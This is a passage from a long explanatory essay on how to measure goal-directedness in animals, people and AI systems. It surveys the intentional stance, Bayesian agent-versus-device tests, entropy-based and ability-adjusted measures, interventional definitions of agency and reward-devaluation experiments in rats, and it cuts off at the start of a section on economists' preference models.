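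Psychologists distinguish two kinds of control over behaviour that fit this example. Habitual control is automatic and takes little effort but adjusts poorly when circumstances change, while goal-directed control takes more thought and adjusts better. Since both operate in the same person, the better description can change from one movement to the next. Our ignorance of the brain doesn't settle which description to use, because we know as little about how the brain makes someone flick the switch as about how it makes them look for the torch.

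A program that generates random-looking numbers is the opposite case. It starts from one number and scrambles it repeatedly, and nobody can work out the results in their head. No goal we might ascribe to it helps us predict the next number, even though by the test of difficult computation it has as good a claim to an agent description as a chess program does. "It wants to surprise me", for example, fits any output. When we can't follow a mechanism, we have a reason to look for a shortcut, but there may not be one.

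Lightning is a harder case. An electrician once told Dennett that lightning always wants to find the best way to the ground but sometimes gets tricked into taking a second-best path. Dennett could therefore protect an underground water pump by giving the lightning a more obvious path. The advice was short, practical and accurate enough, and Dennett could use it without studying electricity. But physics already explains what the different strikes have in common, so lightning fails Bennett's test even though the agent description was useful to Dennett.

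We also describe things as agents so readily that the appeal of such a description isn't evidence for it. ELIZA, a program from the 1960s, imitated a psychotherapist by picking out keywords and turning what people typed into questions. Its creator, Joseph Weizenbaum, was startled by how quickly users became emotionally attached to it. A user who believed ELIZA was sympathetic would have predicted its replies less well than someone who knew the keywords.

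Researchers who study goal-directed behaviour, many of them concerned with AI, have suggested further criteria, including foresight. Somebody who pays into a pension is acting on what she expects decades from now, whereas a thermostat responds only to the present temperature. Foresight matters more for judging how dangerous a system might be, because a system with distant goals may have reasons to do harm along the way. It matters less for deciding whether an agent description helps, since we can easily predict the mouse even though its goal is only seconds away.

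Competence also affects how useful an agent description is. A beginner who loses every game of chess still wants to win, and we explain her defeats by what she fails to see. She needs only enough skill for her aim to show in her play. How efficiently she pursues that aim matters more than how skilled she is. The intentional stance predicts the move a rational player would make, so the more often she strays from her goal, the more often it will be wrong. A coach who has watched her for a month might predict her moves better from a list of her usual mistakes.

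## Measuring whether an agent description beats a mechanical one

A fair test would compare the best agent description of a system with the best device description, but an observer rarely knows either one. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) therefore compares a family of many possible agents with a family of many possible devices. The family that better predicts what the system will do becomes the more probable one.

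### Two families of descriptions

Suppose that a system receives an input and produces an output at every step. Write x for the whole sequence of inputs so far and y for the whole sequence of outputs. A device d is a rule that gives a probability to each possible next output, given everything that has happened. The observer doesn't know which rule the system follows, so she averages over all of them, giving each a weight w_d for how plausible it seemed at the start:

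M_d(y | x) = sum over devices d of [w_d × d(y | x)]

In words, the device family's probability for what the system did is a weighted average of the probabilities that its members gave to it.

An agent has a utility function u and an error rate ε. The observer works out which action would bring the agent the most utility in the long run. She expects it to take that action with probability 1 − ε and one of the others with probability ε. Since she doesn't know how competent the agent is, she averages over every error rate from 0 to 1, and then over the possible goals:

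M_g(y | x) = sum over goals u of [w_u × average over ε of π_u,ε(y | x)]

Here π_u,ε(y | x) is the probability that an agent with goal u and error rate ε would have done what the system did.

Before observing anything, Orseau and colleagues give each family a probability of one half. Bayes' rule, which says how evidence should change probabilities, then gives:

P(agent | x, y) = M_g(y | x) / [M_d(y | x) + M_g(y | x)]

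For example, if the agent family gave the observed behaviour a probability of 3 in 1,000 and the device family gave it 1 in 1,000, the probability that the system is an agent would be 3/4.

### Circles, walls and balloons

Orseau and colleagues tried this on a triangle that they steered around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The agent family had four goals, one for each balloon. A device could respond only to its last move and the contents of the cell ahead, which made 24 possible situations. In a new situation, the device family gave each of the four directions a probability of 1/4. After the triangle had made the same move in that situation all n times, the family gave that move a probability of (n + 1)/(n + 4), so it needed a few repetitions before it predicted well.

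Each result below is a negative log likelihood, which is the natural logarithm of the probability that a family gave to the whole trajectory, with the minus sign removed. Lower scores are better. A family whose score is lower by 1 gave the trajectory about 2.7 times the probability, and one whose score is lower by 7 gave it about 1,100 times the probability.

| What the triangle does | Device | Agent |
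|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 |
| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 |
| Reaches the blue balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would do | 83.53 | 72.04 |
| Follows the walls | 20.09 | 45.55 |
| Changes from one balloon to another on the way | 64.49 | 30.30 |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 |

The circling triangle keeps meeting the same situations and responding in the same way, so the device family soon predicts it well. Wanting a balloon doesn't explain going round in circles, and the agent family did worse than guessing each direction with equal probability, which would have scored 34.7. The odds are more than 250 million to one that this triangle is a device.

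When the triangle goes straight to the magenta balloon, the odds are about 940 to one that it is an agent. When it goes to the blue balloon, the odds rise to nearly 100,000 to one, even though it takes almost twice as many steps as it needs. This is because the blue balloon is hard to reach, and a triangle not aiming for it would be unlikely to get there by any route.

The rule "turn when there is a wall ahead" predicts the wall-following triangle's moves without saying that it wants to avoid walls. The paper also prints a figure of 17.24 for how far behind the agent description is. This doesn't match the gap between the two scores, but the agent description is far behind by either figure. However, avoiding walls wasn't one of the four goals, so the experiment didn't test an agent description based on that goal.

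The triangle that changes balloons counts as an agent only if the observer allows for an agent's goal to change. Orseau and colleagues assumed that an agent might switch goals at step t with probability 1/(t + 1). The agent family then scored 30.30 and the device family 64.49, where lower is better. With a single fixed goal, the agent family scored 92.14, so the observer would have classified the triangle as a device.

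The calculation gave the random triangle a 92% probability of being a device, but it only compares the two families with each other. Both did slightly worse than guessing, which would have scored 138.6, so the 92% doesn't mean that the triangle was following a rule.

Orseau and colleagues also discuss AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. Its policy network, which proposes moves, can play well without searching ahead. It just reacts to the current position, as a device does. But a mechanical description of the network would be mostly a long list of apparently arbitrary numbers, whereas "it wants to win at Go" takes a few words. So a system can be purely reactive and still be usefully described as an agent. The mechanical description is better for the stone, because "it wants to reach the ground" doesn't explain why a thrown stone follows a parabola, while Newton's laws predict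 the path directly.

The AlphaGo example is only informal, because running the calculation requires knowing the best moves in Go, which those few words don't supply.

### A light switch and a walk home

The grid world had so few goals that Orseau and colleagues could give each the same weight. For larger families, they suggest weighting descriptions by length. A description that takes L bits to write gets a starting weight of 2^−L, so each extra bit halves the weight. The following calculation shows the effect with invented lengths.

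Suppose that "current flows when the lever is up" takes 20 bits. Shoham's story about a cooperative switch takes 50, because it has to mention wants and beliefs as well as the lever. Both descriptions predict the same output for every flick, so both give a probability of 1 to whatever we observe:

odds of device to agent = (2^−20 × 1) / (2^−50 × 1) = 2^30, or about a billion to one

After ten thousand flicks of the switch, the odds are still about a billion to one against the agent description, because data can't shift the odds between descriptions that make the same predictions. This is true even if the switch is unreliable, provided that both descriptions include the same failure rate.

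Suppose we watch a woman go home from work. Roads close, buses fail to come and friends drop her off in odd places, and each time she can go one of four ways. A table of her responses takes 20 bits to set up, plus 2 bits for each new situation to record which of the four ways she chose. The agent description consists of a street map and her address, which together take 200 bits, and it predicts that she will choose the quickest open route.

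| Different situations observed | Table of responses | Map and address |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22 bits | 200 bits |
| 90 | 200 bits | 200 bits |
| 120 | 260 bits | 200 bits |

If she always takes the quickest route, the two descriptions are equally long after 90 situations. After 120, the agent description is 60 bits shorter, which makes the odds about a billion billion to one in its favour. If she chooses wrongly one time in ten, correcting the agent description takes about 0.63 extra bits per situation, and the two descriptions are equally long after about 131 situations.

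How much her circumstances vary matters more than how long we watch. If she walks down the same street every evening, the table stays at 22 bits for years, and the device description remains better.

### What the observer has to supply

If the device family includes every computer program, not just tables, one of those programs will contain the same map and address, along with a procedure for finding routes. It counts as a device because it takes in the woman's situation and puts out a direction. If the procedure takes 300 bits, the whole program takes 500 and becomes shorter than the table after 240 situations. From then on, the agent description's lead stays at 300 bits, however long we watch.

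Orseau and colleagues make this point in general terms. Under a universal prior, which includes every program and weights each one by length alone, describing an agent as a device makes the description longer by at most the length of an interpreter, a fixed program that turns goals into actions. In the example, the agent description has an advantage because the route-finder's length is counted in device descriptions but not in agent descriptions. That advantage is less informative than the fact that the best device description of the woman contains a route-finder, while the best one of the light switch doesn't.

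One way to weaken the bound is to use a speed prior, which also penalises programs for their running time. A device that has to work out every route is then penalised for the time it spends planning. But agents still get no penalty for planning, and Orseau and colleagues warn that everything may then look like an agent. They suggest compensating with a larger penalty on agents, for instance by giving a goal of length L a weight of 2^−2L. They don't derive that penalty from anything, and a different one could change the result in close cases.

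The grid-world experiments avoid this problem, because a table of 24 responses is too small to contain a planner. But Orseau and colleagues chose both the table and the four goals by hand. If the devices could sense the direction of the magenta balloon, a simple reaction might have predicted the direct route as well as the goal did. If "visit these cells in turn" had been one of the goals, the circling triangle might have been classified as an agent. Orseau and colleagues acknowledge that the resulting probability is subjective and depends on the observer's background knowledge. They leave open how well the verdicts agree with people's judgements.

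Simon McGregor, who worked on *Agents and Devices*, later helped prove a result that makes this choice harder to avoid. In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024) showed that every deterministic behaviour is the single best way to pursue some goal, given suitable beliefs. For example, the system might believe that any other action would immediately and permanently ruin its chances. This resembles the construction for the twitching robot, with beliefs added. They call the result "in a sense a 'no-go theorem'" for anyone who hopes to recognise agents by some special feature of their behaviour, and they cite the Bayesian test as an approach that has to overcome it.

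This objection can be answered for the Bayesian test, which doesn't weight all goals equally. A belief that spells out every required action is about as long as the table of responses, so giving longer descriptions less weight makes it improbable. But this answer depends entirely on the weights, and McGregor and colleagues admit that their framework doesn't yet provide a way to determine which goals and beliefs are more natural to ascribe.

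They also regard agent and device descriptions as compatible explanations of the same behaviour. If they are right, "the probability that the woman is an agent" is a misleading phrase, because both descriptions of her can be accurate. Orseau and colleagues similarly explain their number as how much sense it makes to call something an agent. Bayes' rule can still compare the two descriptions, but a 99% result doesn't mean there is a 99% chance that something extra inside her makes her an agent.

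In *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, Biehl and Virgo (2022) propose a test that doesn't require comparing the agent description with a mechanical one. They take a system's internal workings and a decision problem in which some facts are hidden, and check whether the internal states can be consistently interpreted as beliefs about those facts, with the system acting optimally given those beliefs. The answer is yes or no for each decision problem. It doesn't show whether the agent description is useful to someone who already understands the workings.

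### Comparing with chance

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, also start from Dennett's idea that we may ascribe goals when doing so helps us predict. Instead of a family of devices, though, they compare the agent description with random guessing. They call their measure maximum entropy goal-directedness, and it takes four steps:

1. Choose a decision, such as which way a mouse turns, and a utility function that the decision might serve.
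2. For each average utility that the mouse could achieve, find the behaviour that achieves it while being as random as possible in every other respect.
3. Pick whichever of these behaviours best predicts what the mouse actually does.
4. Subtract the accuracy of a guess that gives every option the same probability.

Entropy is a measure of randomness, and maximising it keeps the observer from assuming anything about the mouse beyond how well it does. Step 2 covers every level of success, so a clumsy mouse can still count as pursuing cheese. In symbols:

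MEG_U(π) = max over π′ of E_π { sum over decisions of [log π′(decision | what the mouse observes) − log(1 / number of options)] }

Here U is the utility function, π is the mouse's actual behaviour, π′ ranges over the model behaviours from step 2, and E_π is an average over what the mouse really does. When there is only one decision, the model behaviours have a simple form:

π′(option) = exp(β × utility of the option) / sum over all options of exp(β × utility)

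The number β measures how rational the modelled mouse is. When β is 0, the mouse chooses at random, and as β grows, it takes the best option more reliably.

In MacDermott and colleagues' example, a mouse sees cheese appear on its left or right with equal probability. Getting the cheese has a utility of 1, and missing it has a utility of −1. This mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. The model matches it when β = log 2, because 2 / (2 + ½) = 0.8. The score, using natural logarithms, is then:

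- accuracy of the model: 0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2 = −0.50
- accuracy of guessing: log ½ = −0.69
- goal-directedness: −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19

A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a single choice between two options, and one that ignores the cheese scores 0. A mouse that runs away from the cheese 80% of the time scores 0.19, the same as one that goes to it 80% of the time, because β can be negative. MacDermott and colleagues point out that anyone who finds this odd can make the score negative when behaviour is worse than chance.

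Multiplying all the utilities by 2 or adding 10 to them does not change the score. This is appropriate because utilities have no natural zero or unit. The maximum score grows with the number of decisions and options, because a longer task can provide more evidence. A score of 0.69 is therefore the maximum for one turn in a maze but low for twenty turns.

Comparing with chance makes the measure simpler but also less demanding. Suppose we say a light switch has the goal of making the lamp match the lever. It succeeds every time and scores 0.69, the same as the perfect mouse. The score reflects how well the switch's behaviour serves that goal, but doesn't account for the simpler mechanical description that predicts the behaviour just as well.

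The score also depends on which outcomes the observer considers. If she allows goals about the system's own actions, every deterministic system can get the maximum score, just as the twitching robot did. MacDermott and colleagues therefore suggest considering only goals about other things, such as where the mouse ends up. But if the observer leaves out something the system pursues, the score may be misleadingly low. They conclude that a low score shows a lack of evidence for goal-directedness, but the system may still be goal-directed.

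One test of the measure used a small grid where an agent had to reach a corner without being blown off a cliff. As the agent chose at random more often, its score fell towards 0. A second test made the task easier by enlarging the target from one square to four. The score for the true goal fell, because more ways of behaving would now succeed and success was weaker evidence of trying. But the score for whichever goal fitted best stayed high, because the agent always headed for the nearest part of the target and so looked as if it wanted only those squares.

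Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, also compare with chance but don't need a list of goals. They imagine two ways of producing a behaviour: picking one at random, or picking a goal at random and then finding a nearly optimal way to pursue it. Their measure is the ratio of the two probabilities:

G(behaviour) = P(behaviour | random goal, pursued well) / P(behaviour | random behaviour)

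In small artificial worlds with ten states, the best predictor of which method had produced a behaviour was how often the behaviour kept the system in the same state. Behaviours that scored as more goal-directed on the measure tended to change state more often and reach more states. This makes sense on average, although an agent already in the state it prefers will also stay there.

### Missing cheese, stones and black holes

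In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) test MacDermott and colleagues' definition with three awkward variations on the mouse example.

- There is no cheese in the grid. No route is better than any other, so a mouse wandering at random behaves just like one that is doing its best to find cheese.
- A stone replaces the mouse. It can't move, so again its random behaviour and its optimal behaviour are the same.
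- A black hole replaces the cheese. Whichever way the mouse turns, it ends up in the black hole, so it may look like a dedicated collector of black holes.

MacDermott and colleagues proved that a system always scores 0 for a goal it can't affect. If every action has the same utility, the model behaviour from step 2 is random choice, which predicts no better than guessing. Rajcic and Søgaard later concluded from the missing cheese that the definition is too permissive, because anything would count as pursuing whatever lies beyond its influence. This does seem to follow from the verbal definition, that a system is goal-directed to the extent that the hypothesis that it is optimising predicts what it does, but it doesn't follow from the formula.

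Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge this in a footnote but object that, without cheese, 0 is also the highest possible score, so all behaviours are equally goal-directed. They are right about the arithmetic, but this is only a small problem for a measure of evidence, since we can't learn whether a mouse likes cheese by watching it in an empty grid. It is a bigger problem if we want to measure a property the mouse keeps from one grid to another, because a mouse that loves cheese and a mouse that hates it both score 0 in the empty grid.

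The stone also scores 0, because it has only one option, so guessing predicts it perfectly and no goal can improve on that. For the black hole, Rajcic and Søgaard say that whether the reply works depends on how we set up the problem. If we distinguish outcomes only by whether the mouse ends up in the hole, both directions have the same utility and the mouse scores 0. But if we also distinguish them by route, a mouse that always turns left scores the full 0.69 on the goal of entering from the left, and so counts as goal-directed.

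They describe these cases as easily fixed technical problems, but their other objections are more serious. One is that behaviour may not show how specific a goal is. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want that piece of cheese, any cheese or just an end to its hunger, and it may want to eat the cheese now or hide it for later. It would make the same run in each case. In the cliff experiment, too, the agent's behaviour suggested a narrower target than the real one.

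Rajcic and Søgaard also object that the measure assumes a single agent in surroundings that behave according to fixed probabilities. They imagine two mice competing for the same cheese. If one sees the other walk away from it, she has to decide whether he is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. Each mouse's best move depends on what the other chooses. Game theory can handle such cases, but the calculations grow exponentially with the number of possible decisions. From these and other problems, Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively.

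### Allowing for ability

The mouse that finds the cheese 80% of the time might be only mildly interested, or it might be desperate for cheese and have a bad nose. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate these possibilities by comparing what a system achieves with what it could have achieved by making full use of its abilities:

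goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (best result possible with its abilities − random result)

All three results are averages. A score of 1 means the system used its abilities fully, and 0 means it did no better than chance. A score above 1 means somebody has underestimated its abilities.

Under the formula, the mouse's score depends on how reliably it can smell where the cheese is. The mouse's average utility is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−1) = 0.6, and a random mouse would average 0. If the mouse can always smell where the cheese is, it could have averaged 1, so it scores 0.6. If its nose is right only 80% of the time, 0.6 was the best it could do, so it scores 1.

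Rajcic and Søgaard suggest that this correction could in principle handle the stone and the black hole, because it accounts for how little the system can do. For each, the actual, random and best results are the same, so the formula divides zero by zero and gives no score, which is arguably better than a score of 0.

The difficulty is finding out what a system could have done. Everitt and colleagues gave language models a set of blocks between 5 and 10 cm high and asked them to build the tallest possible tower out of two. The models could measure any block as often as they liked, but each measurement was typically off by about 10%. In a separate task, a model only had to estimate the height of one block. The researchers used its errors on that task to simulate how tall a tower it would build if it estimated every block as accurately.

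Most models fell short of what they could do. They all took fewer measurements per block when building a tower than when estimating a height was the whole task. One model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and then continued without taking them. Telling a model to "really go for it" improved its results, but they remained well below what it was capable of. The models ranked in roughly the same order on four tasks, which suggests that the score reflects something fairly stable about each model.

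The method works only if the small task shows a model's full ability. A model that is careless on the small task too will appear less able than it is, and therefore more goal-directed. The score also covers only the goal that the researchers set. A model that stops measuring early might be pursuing another goal, such as finishing quickly. And because the formula takes the goal as given, it measures how fully a system pursues that goal, not whether the agent description beats a mechanical one.

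Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) say in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* that there is still no established method for attributing goals reliably. They had a language model navigate to a goal square in grids of different sizes. It made more mistakes in larger grids and those with more walls, which might reflect either its ability or its pursuit of the goal. They therefore also changed the grids without changing their difficulty, for example by rotating them or swapping the start with the goal. These changes did not significantly affect its performance, as we would expect if it was responding to the goal and the walls rather than to quirks of the layout.

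They then added a key that opened nothing. The model still picked it up in 17% of trials, and 75% of its wrong moves took it closer to the key. When two routes to the goal were equally short and one had a useless key on it, the model picked up the key about two thirds of the time. An observer could predict most of what this model did from the goal of reaching the square, but would predict its mistakes and its choices between equally good routes better by adding a mechanical rule, "move towards keys".

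## Testing for goals by changing the consequences of action

When a rock blocks a pipe, everything it has done so far fits the goal of stopping the water. But in a wider pipe it would sit there in the same way while the water ran past. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit, by contrast, would probably change the price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) propose in *Discovering Agents* that an agent is a system that would change its policy (its rule for what to do in each situation) if its actions had different effects. A system doesn't meet this definition just because its past behaviour fits a goal, since even a perfect fit could be accidental.

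Kenton and colleagues argue that Orseau and colleagues' test could mistake a rock for an agent because it uses only what a system actually does. This seems a little unfair, since the test also allows descriptions of the system as a device, and "it stays put" is a very short one. The objection works better against the method of comparing a system with chance, which gave a light switch the highest possible score. Their point about very simple systems is stronger. If a system only ever makes one choice between two options, its behaviour is already so easy to describe that assuming a goal couldn't make the description shorter. We can still ask whether the system would have chosen differently if the consequences had been different.

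### Plasticity and persistence

An older account of goals also relied on how systems respond to change. By the 1940s, engineers were building machines that corrected their own course, such as heat-seeking missiles, and in 1943 the mathematician Norbert Wiener and two colleagues proposed that machines and animals could have goals in the same sense. Tugby (2024), in *The property of goal-directedness*, sets out the "cybernetic" account that grew from this work. It says that a system is directed towards an outcome if its behaviour has two features:

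- Plasticity: the system reaches the outcome from different starting points or by different routes.
- Persistence: when something disturbs the system, it makes changes that keep it on course for the outcome.

A falcon will head for its prey from anywhere in a field and change course if the prey moves. The human body keeps its temperature near 37°C in many different surroundings and compensates when the air suddenly turns cold. Both features can be described without mentioning wanting or intending, so the account seemed able to explain goals in purely causal terms. It also made the designer's intentions irrelevant, so a weapon could be directed towards killing innocent people even if nobody had meant it to be.

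The account had trouble excluding things that plainly have no goals. A marble released anywhere on the side of a bowl comes to rest at the bottom, and it rolls back if nudged. The philosopher Ernest Nagel added a condition to exclude such simple physical processes, but Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, finds the condition obscure and thinks that no version of the account has succeeded. He also points out that people are often not persistent. When an attempt fails, they may try something else, change their goal or give up, and we don't conclude that they never had the goal.

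Okasha doubts that plasticity and persistence pick out a single kind of thing. A tadpole turning into a frog, a salmon finding its home stream and a person writing an article all reach an endpoint despite disturbances, but we learn nothing about one by studying how another works. Perhaps we group them together only because they all remind us of someone pursuing an aim.

### The cat at the mousehole

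Many systems have goals they never reach. A salmon may swim towards a stream that has dried up, and a badly adjusted machine may overshoot its target every time. If having a goal means reliably reaching an outcome, it is hard to say what these systems are aiming at. The philosopher Israel Scheffler described a cat crouching in front of a mousehole from which nothing emerges. The cat seems to be hunting a mouse, but its crouching fits the goal of catching a bird equally well.

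The natural reply is that if a mouse had appeared, the cat would have chased it. This is a counterfactual, a claim about what would have happened in circumstances that didn't arise. Tugby thinks counterfactuals are the cybernetic account's best hope, but shows that they face the same difficulties as attempts to define dispositions such as fragility.

Suppose the cat's owner offers it salmon, which it prefers, whenever a mouse appears. The cat would then abandon the mouse, although it had been hunting mice until that moment. Philosophers call this kind of interference a "fink", after an imaginary device that cuts off the power to a live wire whenever anything touches it. We could require that the cat's psychology stay the same throughout, but other obstacles would remain. For example, a bird of prey might always miss its kill because the animals it hunts cast confusing shadows, without any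 change inside the bird.

Counterfactuals can also suggest goals that the animal doesn't have. If a bowl of cream had appeared, the cat would have gone after that too, but it wasn't crouching there to get cream. A bird that always wounds its prey without killing it behaves as if wounding were its aim. Adding "provided that nothing interferes" doesn't help unless we can say what counts as interference. We can't list every possible obstacle, and defining an obstacle as anything that prevents the outcome reduces the definition to a tautology.

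Tugby suggests that we may have to treat goal-directedness as a real property of some complex systems, one that explains what they would do rather than being defined by it. Okasha prefers to look inside the system for something that represents the goal.

These cases are a bigger problem for a definition than for an experiment, because an experimenter can take away the salmon, remove the shadows and run several tests. She can also change what the cat gains by crouching, which is more informative than offering it cream. If the cat learned that mice no longer used the hole and then stopped waiting there, that would be good evidence that it had been waiting for mice.

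### A mouse on ice

Kenton and colleagues turn this kind of experiment into a formal procedure. In their main example, a mouse stands on the middle one of three squares and can head left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse moves the way it intends with probability 0.75 and slips the other way with probability 0.25. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. If the mouse heads right, its chance of getting the cheese is:

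0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

In an ordinary causal graph of this situation, the mouse's choice affects its position, and its position affects whether it gets the cheese. Kenton and colleagues add a "mechanism variable" for each of these three variables, which describes how its value is determined. The mechanism for position is the chance of slipping, the mechanism for getting the cheese is where the cheese tends to be, and the mechanism for the choice is the mouse's decision rule. The experimenter changes one mechanism at a time, holds the others fixed, and checks whether the decision rule changes.

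| Chance of moving as intended | Chance that the cheese is on the right | Chance of cheese if it heads right | Chance of cheese if it heads left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.30 |

A mouse that wants cheese will head right in the top and bottom rows and left in the other two. A mouse that always turns right does the same in the top row, so someone who watched only that row couldn't tell them apart.

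Most mechanisms in nature don't respond to each other like this. Air gets colder with altitude in the same way in a flat country as in a mountainous one. The mouse's decision rule is unusual because it depends on what happens further along the causal chain.

Two further checks show what the mouse is after. In the first, the experimenter makes the cheese arrive equally often wherever the mouse ends up. If the mouse then stops adjusting to the ice, its position mattered only as a means of getting cheese. In the second, she places the mouse on a random square whatever it chooses, so its choices no longer have any effect. If they still vary with the location of the cheese, their effects can't be the reason.

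The mouse can adapt only to changes it knows about, so the experimenter has to keep each new arrangement in place for many trials while the mouse learns. Kenton and colleagues prove that their procedure correctly identifies every decision and goal, but the proof assumes that agents always choose the best option available and always break ties in the same way, and real mice do neither. The procedure can also miscount agents, because it treats a person and a robot as one agent if they are working towards exactly the same goal.

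### Including the maker

Suppose someone alters a heater so that it cools the room. The thermostat will still switch the heater on whenever the room is cold, making the room colder, so the thermostat isn't an agent by Kenton and colleagues' definition. But its designers would have built a different thermostat if they had known about the altered heater, so the thermostat together with the process that created it counts as an agent.

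Kenton and colleagues say that most programs that learn by trial and error are not agents once training is over, because their policy is fixed and won't adapt to a change in what their actions do. The training process does count as an agent, because repeating it under the new conditions would produce a different policy. Kenton and colleagues consider it an important insight that simple agents owe much of their goal-directedness to whatever made them.

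By the same reasoning, the rock in the pipe would count as part of an agent if a plumber had chosen it to fit. That seems right, but only the plumber would have wanted to stop the water.

Living things raise the same question. Portia spiders take long detours to reach their prey, losing sight of it on the way. They seem to study the route before setting off, but Okasha reports that experiments found no planning. The spider follows a simple rule about horizontal lines in its field of view, which usually leads it to the prey. If horizontal lines led away from the prey, the spider would presumably still follow them. Natural selection might then favour a different rule, but only over many generations.

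### Rats and food they no longer want

Psychologists changed the consequences of animals' actions long before anyone drew these graphs. In *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, Adams and Dickinson (1981) trained hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of food and gave them another kind for free. They then gave some of the rats an aversion to the food they had earned and the others an aversion to the free food. Finally, they let the rats press the lever again, but gave them no food for it.

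The rats that had developed an aversion to the earned food pressed less, whether the two foods had come on separate days or had alternated within a session. A general loss of appetite wouldn't explain the difference, because both groups had developed aversions, which later tests confirmed were about equally strong.

Withholding the food during the test was essential, because if pellets had arrived, the rats could have learned from experience that pressing now produced something nasty. Without pellets, they had to combine what they had learned separately about pressing, which produced this food, and about the food, which was bad.

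Experimenters can also devalue a food by letting an animal eat its fill. In *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, mice could eat either the flavour they had earned by pressing or a different one for 45 minutes before each test. Each mouse took both tests. Mice with limited training pressed less after filling up on the earned flavour than on the other, although they had eaten similar amounts of each.

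*A Sequential Sampling Approach to the Integration of Habits and Goals* cites Adams, among others, for the classic finding that moderately trained animals press less once the food has lost its value, while extensively trained animals, whose pressing has become habitual rather than goal-directed, keep pressing for food they no longer want. According to *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior*, an animal has the goal in memory when it performs a goal-directed action but not when it performs a habit, even if the habit eventually gets it to the same goal.

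But extensive practice doesn't always produce a habit. In *On the interrelation between alcohol addiction–like behaviors in rats*, 44 rats learned to press a lever for alcohol. Drinking alcohol before the test still reduced their pressing after 50 sessions, and again after at least 100, though individual rats varied. By contrast, the 13 rats in *Lever Insertion as a Salient Stimulus Promoting Insensitivity to Outcome Devaluation* pressed less for a devalued reward after one session, but no longer did so after six. Their lever slid into the cage at the start of every trial, which gave them a clear cue to press. The experiments also differed in other ways, including the reward, but the number of sessions clearly isn't the only factor.

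Dickinson had already suggested an explanation. A well-trained rat presses at a steady rate and so rarely finds out what happens when it presses less. Once it stops experiencing a connection between how much it presses and how much food it gets, the pressing becomes independent of the food. He found support in rats with little training, which also tended to become insensitive when the experimenter made the amount of food depend only weakly on how much they pressed.

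Dickinson also proposed a stricter standard, which Okasha discusses. An animal's behaviour counts as goal-directed only if it changes when the outcome loses its value and the animal can learn that the outcome now depends on a different action. The second requirement is close to Kenton and colleagues' definition. Okasha thinks this requirement is too strict, since an animal could act on something like a desire and a belief without being able to learn new causal connections. If he is right, an animal that cannot learn them may still have a goal.

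### Mixed results in people

The evidence that practice turns people's actions into habits is less consistent. *A Sequential Sampling Approach* says that researchers have repeatedly found this effect of extensive training in humans as well as animals. But in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, de Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018) report five failed attempts to induce habits experimentally, and contrast the human evidence with the many studies in which overtraining alone produced habits in rats.

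These failures mean that we can't assume a person has stopped acting for a goal just because she has done the same thing many times. But they don't show that people have no habits. Someone who flicks a dead light switch during a power cut has usually had years of practice, far more than an experiment can provide. People in a laboratory may also pay unusual attention to what they are doing. And if Dickinson's explanation is right, repetition may be the wrong thing to increase.

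### What the experimenter still chooses

Two rats can press a lever for food at the same rate throughout training, yet when the food loses its value, one presses less while the other keeps pressing. The rats already differ before anyone runs the test, and they would differ however we described their past pressing, so the difference belongs to the territory. The test doesn't show what produces the difference, or whether the rat that presses less ranks all its options as a preference-maximising model assumes.

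If a rat presses a lever just as often after the experimenter changes the food, the food isn't what keeps it pressing, but the rat may still have another goal. It might like pressing levers, for example. To find out, the experimenter would have to change something else, such as how the lever feels, so she always has to decide which outcomes to test.

The experimenter also has to decide how long to give the rat to adapt. A rat that keeps pressing when no food arrives would probably stop after enough trials in which pressing produced food that disgusted it. The rat adapts if she counts this learning as part of the system, but not if she counts only the habit it has already formed, just as the thermostat doesn't adapt when considered without its designers.

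MacDermott and colleagues make a related objection to *Discovering Agents*. The mouse example can be drawn with or without mechanism variables, and Kenton and colleagues' procedure finds an agent only in the version that has them, but MacDermott and colleagues object that nobody has defined what makes a variable a mechanism. *Discovering Agents* does offer a practical guide. Changing a mechanism means changing the arrangement for every trial, so that the mouse can learn about it, while changing an ordinary variable means interfering in a single trial after the learning is over. This makes the distinction usable, but someone still has to say where the learning ends. MacDermott and colleagues accept that their own measure has the opposite weakness, because it covers only the conditions in which the system has been operating. They suggest that interventions might help separate real goals from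 ones that merely happen to fit those conditions.

Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that their results depend on which variables the modeller includes, a choice they call a frame. They give the example of a designer who draws a blueprint for a thermometer, which someone then builds and uses to take readings. If the model includes the blueprint, the thermometer and the accuracy of the readings, the procedure labels the blueprint a decision and accuracy its goal. If the modeller leaves out the blueprint, the thermometer becomes the decision. If she leaves out accuracy instead, the goal becomes producing a certain kind of thermometer. These results are consistent with each other, because a different temperature scale would have led the designer to draw a different blueprint, which would have produced a different thermometer.

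## How well preference models predict people

Economists usually test a person by changing prices, which changes what she can afford, and checking whether a single ranking of outcomes could have produced all her choices.

### Choosing from budgets

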